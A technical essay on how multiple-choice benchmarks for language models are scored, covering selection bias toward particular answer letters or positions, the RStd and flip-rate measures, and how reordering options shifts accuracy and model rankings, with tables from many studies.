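The method of combining subject scores affects the overall result but is easy to overlook. In *MMLU reproducibility issue* (2023), a user of the Open LLM Leaderboard couldn't work out how the leaderboard had calculated its MMLU score from the subject results. A member of Hugging Face's team replied that it was the plain average of the subject scores. That average gives every subject equal weight, whereas accuracy over all the questions gives more weight to subjects with more questions. If a model gets 80% of 100 questions right in one subject and 50% of 1,500 in another, the plain average is 65%, but accuracy over all the questions is 52%.

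LLaMA 65B's score from the harness rose by about 15 points between versions, so the program's name isn't enough to identify the code behind a score. Hugging Face therefore published the identifier of the exact code it had run for each program. Developers can also give each test in the harness a version number, which they are supposed to raise whenever a change would affect the results.

Precision and hardware can affect the results because computers round numbers, and different chips or programs may round differently. The developer who tested LLaMA reported that his results were not completely repeatable, and he thought the cause might be how the graphics processors divided up the work. These rounding differences are tiny, but they can change the answer when two letters have almost the same logit.

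Karmakar and Chatterjee advise testers to keep the full text of every reply, so that others can mark it again with a different rule. For letter scoring, the equivalent is to publish the four logits and the option mass for each question. For the whole of MMLU, that is a small file of about 70,000 numbers, which others could use to recalculate the accuracy, confidence and calibration error without running the model.

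## Preferences for particular letters and positions

Moving the correct answers to different letters can change a model's score, even if the rest of the prompt stays the same. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. The question asks what type of energy a radiator gives off, and the options are heat, light, solar and electrical. With heat listed first, the model correctly answered A. The researchers then rotated the options so that heat came second, third and fourth. The model still answered A each time, although A now stood for electrical, solar and light in turn.

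Selection bias is a model's tendency to choose some letters or positions regardless of what the options say. It has two possible causes. A letter preference is extra probability for a letter, whatever option it labels. A position preference is extra probability for an option because of its place in the list, whatever its label. Papers usually call these token bias and position bias.

### Why ordinary prompts confound the two

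Phi-3-mini's answers fit either cause, because in an ordinary prompt A always comes first and D always comes last. Moving the option texts around doesn't help, since the letters stay where they are. Suppose an option's logit is the sum of three parts:

z = s(content) + a(letter) + b(place).

Suppose a(A) is a model's preference for the letter A and b(1) is its preference for the first position. Ordinary prompts always label the first option A and the second B, so we can measure only the sums a(A) + b(1), a(B) + b(2) and so on. Adding one to a(A) and subtracting one from b(1) would not change any answer, so no number of ordinary prompts can separate the two preferences.

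*PageRecall* (2026) reports that a system for answering questions about scientific papers chose D on 22 of 50 questions, about twice as often as expected by chance. Its developers couldn't tell from one ordering of the answers whether it preferred the letter D or the last position. The fix depends on which it is, because changing the labels might remove a preference for the letter but wouldn't affect a preference for the position.

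Either cause is plausible, because Wong and colleagues found that models seem to select a place in the list first and then retrieve its letter. A preference could arise at either stage.

### Moving every correct answer to one letter

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known study of these preferences, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, mostly without examples in the prompt. They scored the 19 open models, from the LLaMA, Llama 2, Vicuna and Falcon families, by the probability of each answer letter. The other model, GPT-3.5, didn't return probabilities, so they used the first token it generated.

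Their answer-moving test put the correct answer to every MMLU question under A, then B, then C, then D. The table gives accuracy in percent for the six models they report in detail. The last column is the placement range, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four results.

| Model | Original | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D | Placement range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 | 27.0 |
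| Vicuna 1.3 33B | 57.0 | 59.5 | 58.6 | 65.8 | 44.8 | 21.0 |
| Falcon 40B | 51.8 | 46.3 | 45.2 | 64.8 | 47.9 | 19.6 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 | 30.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 | 13.3 |

LLaMA-30B scored 53.1% on the original test, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. It was 14 points behind GPT-3.5 on the original test but almost three points ahead when every correct answer was A.

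Each of the four letters gave the highest accuracy for at least one of the six models. Falcon 40B was most accurate at C and its instruction-tuned version at D.

Within one model, the preference was moderately stable across subjects and benchmarks. Without examples, LLaMA-30B leaned towards A and B on all three tests, and GPT-3.5 towards B and C. Ok and colleagues found similar stability in 41 open models. They estimated each model's preference from 5% of a benchmark's questions, then examined the answers to the remaining questions that changed when the options were reordered. Those answers were strongly skewed towards the letters the model was estimated to prefer. The cosine similarity between the two patterns, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for no relation, was 0.87 on four-option tests.

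### RStd

A simple way to measure selection bias is to count how often a model picks each letter. Zheng and colleagues did this on 1,000 MMLU questions, with 250 correct answers under each letter. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%, while GPT-3.5 chose C most often, at 32.3%.

Counting works here only because the researchers balanced the correct answers. If C were correct on 40% of a test's questions, a perfect model would choose C 40% of the time and look biased. Their preferred measure, RStd, avoids this by using the recall of each letter, which is the model's accuracy on the questions whose correct answer carries that letter. If r(ℓ) is the recall of letter ℓ, r̄ is the average recall and K is the number of letters, then

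RStd = √( Σ (r(ℓ) − r̄)² / K ).

A perfect model has a recall of 100% for every letter, and therefore an RStd of zero, no matter how the correct answers are distributed among the letters. For LLaMA-30B, the four accuracies in the answer-moving test have a mean of 53.4% and a standard deviation of 9.7 points. That standard deviation is close to the model's RStd of 8.5 on the original test, but the two differ because each letter is the correct answer to a different set of questions in the original test.

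Calculating RStd requires the answer key, and the result does not show which letters a model favours. Chance also raises it above zero, more so on short tests. ARC-Challenge has 1,165 four-option questions, or about 290 per letter. At an accuracy of 84%, each recall has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a model with no preference would typically have an RStd of nearly two points. On MMLU, which has 12 times as many questions, chance alone would give a model like GPT-3.5 an RStd of about 0.7 points.

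### Shuffling the letters and removing them

Zheng and colleagues ran two experiments to separate letter preferences from position preferences. In the first, they shuffled the labels, so that a list might run B, D, A, C from top to bottom. Each letter then appeared in every position across the test, so position preferences should average out, and any remaining imbalance between letters should come from the letters themselves. In the second, they removed the labels and had the model give the text of its chosen option, so any remaining imbalance should come from position.

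The table gives the results for GPT-3.5, along with several other changes to the prompt.

| Prompt | MMLU RStd | MMLU accuracy (%) | ARC RStd | ARC accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default, A to D | 5.5 | 67.2 | 3.3 | 84.3 |
| Letters shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9 | 3.7 | 80.3 |
| Letters removed | 1.0 | 66.7 | 0.6 | 84.9 |
| Letters in parentheses | 8.1 | 66.5 | 4.0 | 82.4 |
| Lower-case letters | 6.8 | 67.0 | 2.1 | 83.1 |
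| Numbers instead of letters | 3.8 | 65.8 | 2.1 | 82.3 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 6.1 | 66.3 | 3.9 | 84.2 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 4.5 | 66.8 | 3.4 | 84.5 |

On MMLU, shuffling the letters barely changed RStd, while removing them reduced it to about the level expected by chance. Zheng and colleagues conclude that letter preference is the main cause of selection bias and that position preference is weaker and less regular. The ARC figures support this conclusion only weakly, since most are within a point or two of the level expected by chance.

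Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been randomly shuffled and that it should consider them fairly did not reduce the imbalance. Asking it to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) reduced RStd by only one point on MMLU. Using other symbols did not remove the imbalance either, and putting the letters in parentheses made it worse. The researchers take this as evidence of letter preference, but a position preference would also persist when the symbols change, because A, a, 1 and (A) all label the first option.

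### How far the conclusion holds

Removing the letters also changes how the tester gets the answer, which weakens the experiment. GPT-3.5 had to write out a whole option instead of one letter. For the open models, the researchers compared the length-normalised likelihoods of the option texts, as in the hybrid format described earlier. A fall in RStd could therefore come from losing the letters or from getting the answer differently.

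*ABCD* (2026) separately varied the option labels and the method of reading the answer on NonsenseQA, a test on which an unbiased model's answers should look random. The method of reading the answer affected bias more than the labels did. Bias was lowest when every option had the same label and answers were matched on their full text. This suggests that part of what Zheng and colleagues attributed to letters came from their change in scoring.

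Their results for the open models are also less clear than those for GPT-3.5. The table shows some of them for MMLU without examples.

| Model | RStd with letters | RStd without | Accuracy with letters (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 18.5 | 5.2 | 33.7 | 33.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.4 | 2.6 | 34.6 | 29.1 |
| LLaMA-30B | 8.5 | 7.0 | 53.1 | 49.3 |
| Vicuna 1.3 33B | 8.2 | 6.0 | 57.0 | 57.1 |
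| Falcon 40B | 6.7 | 6.1 | 51.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.5 | 9.6 | 50.8 | 44.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.1 | 4.9 | 64.0 | 58.9 |

LLaMA-30B, the most striking case in the answer-moving test, kept most of its imbalance without the letters, and two Llama 2 models became more biased. Across all 20 models, removing the letters lowered RStd by 6.4 points on average, but much of that drop came from weak models with very large imbalances. Among the 12 models that got more than half the questions right, average RStd fell from 8.9 to 4.9, leaving over half of the imbalance.

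Zheng and colleagues suggest that the preferences for letters and positions may partly cancel in the Llama 2 models. In the formula above, suppose a(A) is 0.5 and b(1) is −0.7. The first option then loses 0.2 logits with letters and 0.7 without them. The two RStd values therefore can't be used to calculate how much of the bias comes from letters and how much from position.

Shuffling the letters avoids the scoring problem because the model still answers with a letter. Grouping the results by letter measures only letter preference, but a tester could group the same answers by position to measure position preference. A drawback of shuffling is that a list lettered B, D, A, C is unusual, and GPT-3.5 lost more than three points of accuracy on such lists.

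Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, later tried to separate preferences for letters from preferences for positions. They tested Claude 3 Haiku on MMLU with and without labels and with the options in fixed or random order. They measured how far the model's choices were from an even spread using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the spread is perfectly even. With labels and fixed order, the divergence was 0.0191. Removing the labels reduced it to 0.0101, randomizing the order to 0.0033, and doing both to 0.0018. Random order can even out the choices by spreading the correct answers more evenly, so its larger effect doesn't show that position matters more than the letter.

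Accuracy stayed above 64% with either change alone but dropped to 23.8% with both. Jeong and colleagues think the model had been relying on labels and order as shortcuts. An error in marking the answers seems more likely, because the prompt still contained the question and all four options, yet accuracy was slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

### The case for position

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated the two causes without removing any letters. Their method compares a standard prompt with three altered ones. With the greenhouse question from earlier, the lists would look like this:

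| Prompt | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A. pizza | B. lollipops | C. French beans |
| Letters reversed | C. pizza | B. lollipops | A. French beans |
| Order reversed | C. French beans | B. lollipops | A. pizza |
| Both reversed | A. French beans | B. lollipops | C. pizza |

The second list swaps the letters of the first and last options but leaves every option in its place. The third swaps the places of those two options, and each keeps its letter. The letters are out of order in both lists, so any harm from that should affect them about equally. The table gives the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model's answer changed from the one it gave with the standard prompt.

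| Model | Letters reversed | Order reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 15.9 | 25.6 | 32.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 19.0 | 32.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.2 | 31.0 | 28.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 51.5 | 66.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 38.9 | 39.2 | 54.7 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 55.1 | 49.6 | 42.6 |

Across six benchmarks, the three commercial models (PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5) were more sensitive to the order of the options than to their letters in 17 of 18 cases. The exception was PaLM 2 on Winogrande, which has two options per question. Results for the Llama 2 models were mixed. The 13B and 70B versions were more sensitive to letters in 9 of 12 cases, usually by a small margin. The gap was much larger on Winogrande, where reversing the letters changed 89% of the 13B model's answers and reversing the order changed 4%.

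These results don't necessarily contradict those of Zheng and colleagues, even for GPT-3.5. RStd detects a preference that is consistent across a whole test, while Wei and colleagues counted every change of answer. If reversing the list moves half of the changed answers towards the top and half towards the bottom, the count can be high without any overall preference for a position. Reordering also changes which options the model has processed before it reaches each one, which could affect its answer even if it has no preference for first or last place. The experiment is good evidence that order affects answers, but weaker evidence of a fixed position preference. Wei and colleagues also had the models write their answers in brackets, so their figures may not apply exactly to letter scoring.

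Several 2026 studies do find that models consistently favour a particular position. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested a model from the Qwen family on choosing the best of several images, with two-character codes in place of letters. The model still picked the first image in 51.8% of cases, compared with the 27.8% expected from an even spread. The codes were unrelated to the order of the images, so a preference for particular codes can't easily explain this.

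*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested models on legal questions by showing them only the options, with the correct one placed in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct one in position j equals how often it chooses position j, so its four accuracies must add up to one. A higher total means that the options themselves contain clues to the answer, which lets the test separate position preference from clues in the wording. When the researchers changed the labels, Claude Sonnet's preference for the last position varied in size but persisted. The researchers describe the bias as primarily positional and secondarily dependent on the label, and contrast this with the account of Zheng and colleagues.

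Position also matters when the list is long. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, gave models up to 160 numbered candidates and scored each by the probability of its number, a method close to letter scoring. The models' choices concentrated near the start of the list, even when the researchers reversed the numbering. But preferences among 80 or 160 candidates may not resemble those among four options.

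Whether the letter or the position has more influence depends on the task as well as the model. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) tested a model after training it to give consistent answers. On JudgeBench, a test of judging other models' answers, consistency was 79.0% when only the labels moved and 45.5% when only the order of the answers changed. On PreferenceBench, another such test, the figures were closer, at 62.8% and 66.9%. The training had moved letters and positions together, so these results describe the preferences that remained afterwards rather than those of an ordinary model.

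Models do prefer particular positions, and letter preferences are stronger than position preferences in only some models. In an ordinary test with the options labelled A to D in order, each letter always has the same position, so the tester sees only the combined effect. Zheng and colleagues' correction, PriDe, therefore removes both preferences together.

### Where the preferences come from

Letter frequencies in the training text may contribute to a model's letter preference, but they don't determine it alone. They are the simplest explanation, since "A" is also an English word and exam answer keys may use some letters more than others. Zheng and colleagues considered this explanation but found no consistent pattern within model families, even though models in a family trained on the same data. LLaMA-30B, for instance, did not share all its preferences with the other LLaMA models. The researchers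 suspect that the composition and order of the data interact with model size and training settings.

Experiments that change the training give more direct evidence. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to questions with either two or ten options. It then tested them on ten-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A to J. Models trained on two options chose A and B too often. Models trained on ten options spread their answers almost evenly, and the original models were in between. Training can therefore create or reduce a preference, but this experiment can't show whether the models learned to favour the letters A and B or the first two positions.

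*Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024) similarly found that the examples used in fine-tuning affected the size of the bias and which options it favoured. Model size had no consistent effect. After fine-tuning on letters alone, Llama 2 13B was less biased than Llama 2 7B on MMLU but more biased on CommonsenseQA.

Models may also pass on preferences to other models through the questions they write. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models place the correct answers unevenly when they generate multiple-choice questions, and that some larger models do this more than smaller ones. If a developer trains another model on such questions without shuffling the options, the correct answers in its training data will be unevenly placed too.

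Solved examples in the prompt are another source of these preferences. Wei and colleagues summarise earlier work on GPT-3, which found that models tend to repeat the most frequent answer in the examples and the answer nearest the end of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that including five examples usually reduced selection bias but could also change its direction. For instance, LLaMA-30B avoided C without examples but favoured it with five.

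Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, found that adding five examples raised the placement range of Qwen3 1.7B on MMLU from 15.3 to 56.9 points. They suggest that the correct letters in the examples may have been unevenly distributed, but they used one fixed set of examples, so they didn't isolate this cause. A cleaner test would keep the example questions the same and change only which letters are correct.

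A position preference could also come from the network's design. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) explains that only two components of a transformer depend on the order of the text: the causal mask, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens, and the position encoding, which represents where each token is. Any effect of order must enter through one of these, but that doesn't determine which position a trained model will favour.

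Some theoretical work predicts an advantage for early text. Information from the first tokens can reach the end of the prompt by many routes, because every later token can pick it up and pass it on in the next layer. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates the result for a simplified network in which each token takes a plain average of itself and everything before it. If x is a token's place in the prompt, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, its influence after H layers is

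ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) / (H − 1)!.

With one layer, every position in the prompt has an influence of 1. With two layers, the influence is 2.3 a tenth of the way through the prompt, 0.69 in the middle and 0.11 nine tenths of the way through. Adding more layers concentrates the influence further at the start.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) also finds that causal masking favours early text, but adds that common position encodings partly offset this by favouring nearby text. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that theories based on attention alone predict a complete collapse onto the first token, which large models don't show. Its own theory matches these models better because it includes residual connections, which carry each token's own information forward from layer to layer.

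These theories have some support from measurements of how much each part of a text influences a model's output, but they explain much less about multiple-choice answers. Lin and colleagues found that models' attention didn't match their choices in lists of 80 candidates. Llama 3.1 8B spread its attention fairly evenly and Phi-4-mini gave more to later candidates, but both chose early ones too often. An advantage for early text also can't explain why some models favour the last place, or why a model would prefer a letter regardless of its position.

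### Newer models

Li and colleagues repeated the answer-moving test on MMLU with models from 2025 and 2026. The models wrote their answers, so their scores are not based on letter probabilities. The table gives the placement range in points.

| Model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, five examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
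| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3 30B | 8.6 | 19.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

Most of these ranges are well below LLaMA-30B's 27 points. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are much less biased, but the direct-answer results give only mixed support. Without examples, Qwen3 235B had nearly twice the range of Qwen3 8B, and DeepSeek-V4 had five times that of the smaller DeepSeek-V3.2. Reasoning before answering reduced bias more consistently than size did, and DeepSeek-V3.2's thinking mode, which writes out a long chain of reasoning, reduced its bias further. Letter scoring leaves no room for such reasoning, so the direct-answer columns are more relevant to it.

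A model's range can be small in English and much larger in another language. With reasoning but no examples, GPT-5.2's range was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, and Qwen3 32B's was 2.9 in English and 29.5 in Arabic. The tests in other languages had 1,425 questions each, so differences of two or three points could be chance, but the differences here are far larger.

Ok and colleagues tested 41 open models with letter scoring and found that the problem persists. The models come from seven families released between 2024 and 2025 and have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. On tests with at least three options, the average placement range was 16.7 points. A strict statistical test found that models chose letters unevenly in nearly two fifths of all model-benchmark combinations.

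The models in these studies do not all favour the same letter. Some favour A, as is commonly believed. Qwen3 1.7B, when given five examples, was most accurate when the correct answer was at A. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Llama 2 7B chose A on 57% of ARC questions and never chose D. But Llama 2 13B chose A on only 1% of the same questions, and most models in that study leaned towards B or C.

Avoiding D is also common but not universal. Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answers on 899 questions from Chilean teacher exams. They expected a preference for A but found that some models avoided D. They note that their method can't show whether the letter or the last position was responsible. But Falcon 40B Instruct did best with the correct answers at D, and Claude Sonnet leaned towards the last position.

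Ok and colleagues found few preferences that fell steadily from A to D. On average, about half of a model's preference on four-option tests came from a component that was equal for A and D and equal for B and C, such as a preference for the two middle letters.

The direction of a model's position bias can even change with the subject. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) had models choose between items with no correct answer. All the models tended to prefer whichever personal name came first, and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 82% of the time. But when the items were fictional city names, GPT-5 Mini chose the first only 39% of the time. Testers therefore have to measure selection bias for each model, and preferably for each test, instead of correcting for a standard pattern.

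The newest closed models may have little preference left for particular letters. Ok and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on 535 MMLU questions, with the options in four orders and a one-letter reply, and detected no uneven choice of letters in any of them. The statistical test was deliberately conservative and the sample was small, so the study could have missed a slight preference.

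## How often answers change when options are reordered

A model can choose A, B, C and D equally often over a whole test and still change many of its answers when the options are reordered. Counting how often it chooses each letter doesn't reveal this, because changes towards different letters cancel out. Researchers therefore ask each question with its options in several orders and compare the answers, as Robinson and colleagues did to measure symbol binding.

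### Following a question through its rotations

Ok and colleagues reorder the options by rotation, moving the last option to the top and every other option down one place while the labels stay A to D. A four-option question has four rotations, counting the original order, so every option appears once under each letter. The tester records the content of the chosen option rather than its letter.

The table shows the rotations of the radiator question from the previous section. The last column gives Phi-3-mini's answers. The two columns before it show the letters a model would give if it always chose heat or always chose light.

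| Options, from A to D | Always heat | Always light | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| heat, light, solar, electrical | A | B | A (heat) |
| electrical, heat, light, solar | B | C | A (electrical) |
| solar, electrical, heat, light | C | D | A (solar) |
| light, solar, electrical, heat | D | A | A (light) |

Heat was the runner-up in the three rotations that Phi-3-mini got wrong, with 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the rescaled probability.

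A question flips if the chosen content changes in at least one rotation, as it did here. The flip rate is

F = (number of questions that flip) / N.

Calculating the flip rate doesn't require the answer key. A model that chooses the same wrong answer however the options are ordered has a flip rate of zero, so a low flip rate doesn't mean that a model is accurate.

The flip rate depends on how many orders the tester tries. Ok and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks under all 24 orders of four options. The average flip rate was 37.7% with the four rotations and 47.2% with all 24 orders, although the results ranked almost identically either way. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, scored two small Qwen3 models by letter under eight orders. Comparing two orders at a time, they found that the 0.6-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 42% of questions and the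 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28%. Over all eight orders, the models changed their answers at least once on 77% and 55% of questions, respectively. Flip rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used similar sets of orders.

### Flip rate times positional skew

A tester can also pool the answers to all questions in all rotations and calculate each letter's share. The standard deviation of these shares, the pooled SD, is zero if the model chooses every letter equally often. Ok and colleagues proved that the pooled SD is the product of the flip rate and the positional skew.

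The proof starts from the "always heat" column above. A question with a stable answer puts one answer on each letter, so it contributes an even share of 1/K to each of the K letters. Only flipping questions can make the shares uneven. Let g(ℓ) be the share of the flipping questions' answers that falls on letter ℓ, and f(ℓ) the share of all answers. Stable questions make up 1 − F of the test, so

f(ℓ) = (1 − F)/K + F × g(ℓ).

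Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(ℓ) − 1/K = F × (g(ℓ) − 1/K).

The mean of both sets of shares is 1/K, so each side now contains deviations from a mean. Every deviation of f is F times the matching deviation of g, and the same must hold for their standard deviations:

SD(f) = F × SD(g).

SD(g), the positional skew, measures how unevenly the answers to flipping questions are spread across the letters. The following two invented models have almost the same pooled SD for different reasons.

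| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Flipping questions' answers on A, B, C, D | 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.90, 0.033, 0.033, 0.033 |
| Positional skew | 0.094 | 0.375 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 0.31, 0.25, 0.23, 0.21 | 0.315, 0.228, 0.228, 0.228 |
| Pooled SD | 0.0374 | 0.0375 |

The pooled SD does not distinguish Model X from Model Y. Model Y rarely changes its answer when the options are reordered, but when it does, it nearly always chooses A. Model X changes its answer on four times as many questions, but chooses A only slightly more often than the other letters in those cases.

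The same happened with real models, as Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct on PIQA and Llama 3.2 3B on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, had nearly equal pooled SDs from opposite combinations of the two factors. The pooled SD can also mislead a tester comparing two models, because it can be higher for the one that flips less often. Instruction-tuned models usually flipped less often than their base versions, but their remaining flips were sometimes so skewed that the pooled SD rose. The pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in 30% of comparisons between a base model and its tuned version, or 16% when counting only comparisons in which both changes were statistically clear.

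The identity holds for any set of orders that puts every option under every letter equally often. With four random orders shared by all questions, the product typically differed from the pooled SD by about 18%. The identity is arithmetic, so it doesn't explain why a model changes its answer or which letters it favours.

If no question flips, the pooled shares must be even. But a model could also flip on every question and still have a skew of zero, as long as its answers were spread evenly over the letters. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (2024) had already pointed out that this relation holds in only one direction.

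The placement range in the answer-moving test also depends on the flip rate. Let C be the share of questions that the model gets right in every rotation, and h(ℓ) its accuracy on the flipping questions when their correct option is at letter ℓ. With every correct answer at ℓ, accuracy is

a(ℓ) = C + F × h(ℓ).

C is the same for every letter, so

placement range = F × (max h − min h).

The placement range therefore can't exceed the flip rate. RStd splits in the same way if the tester calculates it over the rotations.

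With more than two options, a lower skew doesn't guarantee a smaller placement range. Suppose a model alternates between two options as the list rotates, choosing the letters A, C, C and A. If one of the two options is correct, the model gets the question right when the correct option is at A or C and wrong when it is at B or D. If both are wrong, moving the correct option doesn't change the score, even though the skew is the same.

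### Accuracy, uncertainty and flips

Ok and colleagues measured both factors for their 41 open models on 12 benchmarks. Models flipped less where they were more accurate. Across model-benchmark pairs, the rank correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites. For positional skew, it was only −0.33.

Part of the relation between flips and accuracy is unavoidable. Only one option is correct, so a question that flips produces at least one wrong answer. If a is the average accuracy over the K rotations, then

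F ≤ K × (1 − a).

This arithmetic limit can't fully explain the correlation. With four options, the limit has no effect until accuracy passes 75%, but the correlation was still −0.88 among four-option results below that level. It was −0.89 when the researchers compared flips on one benchmark with accuracy on others.

Answers flip more often on questions where the model's top two options have similar probabilities. In a random pair of one flipping question and one stable question, the flipping one has the smaller gap between its top two options about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions the model got wrong in every rotation, so a small gap isn't just another sign of a wrong answer. The researchers measured only the model's output, so they don't claim that uncertainty causes the flips.

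Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, suggested that a model changes its answer when it is unsure between its top two or three choices and the order of the options favours one of them. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five sets of questions. For each question, they used the answer key to find the orders that helped and hurt the model most.

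| Test, without examples | Model | Original order (%) | Worst orders (%) | Best orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical deduction | GPT-4 | 92.3 | 84.2 | 97.3 |
| Logical deduction | InstructGPT | 64.0 | 24.6 | 98.7 |
| Abstract algebra | GPT-4 | 57.0 | 27.0 | 80.0 |
| Abstract algebra | InstructGPT | 33.0 | 2.0 | 72.0 |

The gaps between best and worst scores ranged from about 13 to 75 points, though later work, including *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), often gives the range as 13 to 85. Each gap is the share of questions that a model gets right in some order and wrong in another. Shuffling a test would change the score by less, because no ordinary shuffle would put every question in its best or worst order at once.

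Some of their evidence for uncertainty is weak. InstructGPT was also sensitive to order on more than 60% of the questions where GPT-4 was, but that overlap could be little more than chance, because InstructGPT's own gaps ranged from 43 to 74 points. A more convincing test on CommonsenseQA moved only the model's top two choices and kept the other options in their original order. This reproduced 63% of GPT-4's gap and 72% of InstructGPT's.

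Whether reordering the options flips an answer depends on the model as well as the question. Khan and colleagues compared each Qwen3 model with a copy whose weights they had rounded to four bits. The question-by-question correlation between the two versions' flips was 0.64 for the larger model but only 0.20 for the smaller one, whose accuracy fell by 14 points after rounding. A list of fragile questions made with one model may therefore be unreliable for predicting which answers flip in another.

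When reordering the options changes a model's answer, the change tends to be towards letters the model prefers, with a similarity of 0.87 on four-option tests. The similarity fell to −0.10 when Ok and colleagues assigned the estimated preferences to the wrong letters.

### Effects on model rankings

Reordering the options matters most to a leaderboard when it reverses the ranking of two models. The usual reference for this effect is *When Benchmarks Are Targets* (Alzahrani and colleagues, 2024), which Ok and colleagues cite. In Ok and colleagues' own study, 15.4% of model pairs changed places on a benchmark in at least one rotation, counting only benchmarks with at least three options.

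A model's accuracy in two rotations can differ by at most its flip rate, so one model's lead over another can change by at most the sum of their flip rates. A ten-point lead can't be reversed if both models flip on 4% of questions, but it could be if both flip on 20%. The lead usually changes by less than this limit, because many flips cancel out or replace one wrong answer with another.

In *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024) proposed giving credit only for questions that a model gets right with the options in both the original order and a shuffled one. They tested ten open models with five examples in the prompt and averaged the results over two shuffles.

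| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Right in both orders (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 80.3 | 75.3 | 6.2 |
| Yi 34B | 75.8 | 67.7 | 10.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 70.6 | 60.7 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.0 | 58.8 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 66.4 | 58.0 | 12.7 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 54.7 | 39.8 | 27.2 |

The new score counts only questions answered correctly in both orders, so it can't be higher than the original. These drops are therefore not falls in accuracy, despite the paper's title. A model that guessed at random would fall from 25% to about 6%, although its accuracy would be 25% in both orders. The score is useful as a stricter test of knowledge. It also affects comparisons between models, shrinking Llama 2 70B's lead over Llama 3 8B Instruct from 2.6 points to 0.8.

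The drops were larger in subjects that require problem solving, such as high school mathematics. On those subjects, Llama 3 70B Instruct lost 10.5% of its score and Gemma 7B Instruct lost 42.9%. One possible reason is that shuffling breaks up the options' logical order. Gupta and colleagues found that more than 95% of MMLU's questions list their options in such an order, for example with numbers from smallest to largest.

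Some options also stop making sense when they are moved. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, sampled 1,140 MMLU questions and found 78 with an option that refers to the others, such as "all of the above". That option was correct in 41 of the 78 questions, and in 37 of those it was option D. "All of the above" is odd as the first option, and an option such as "both A and B" can become false when the letters change. A careful tester would leave these questions in their original order or remove them, since it may be reasonable for the answer to change after reordering.

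### Strong models

Tests of the strongest closed models usually rely on written answers. Hanna and Feng asked two commercial models and two small open models for direct answers under every rotation of the options.

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU flip rate (%) | ARC Challenge accuracy (%) | ARC Challenge flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5 | 22.5 | 94.5 | 8.4 |
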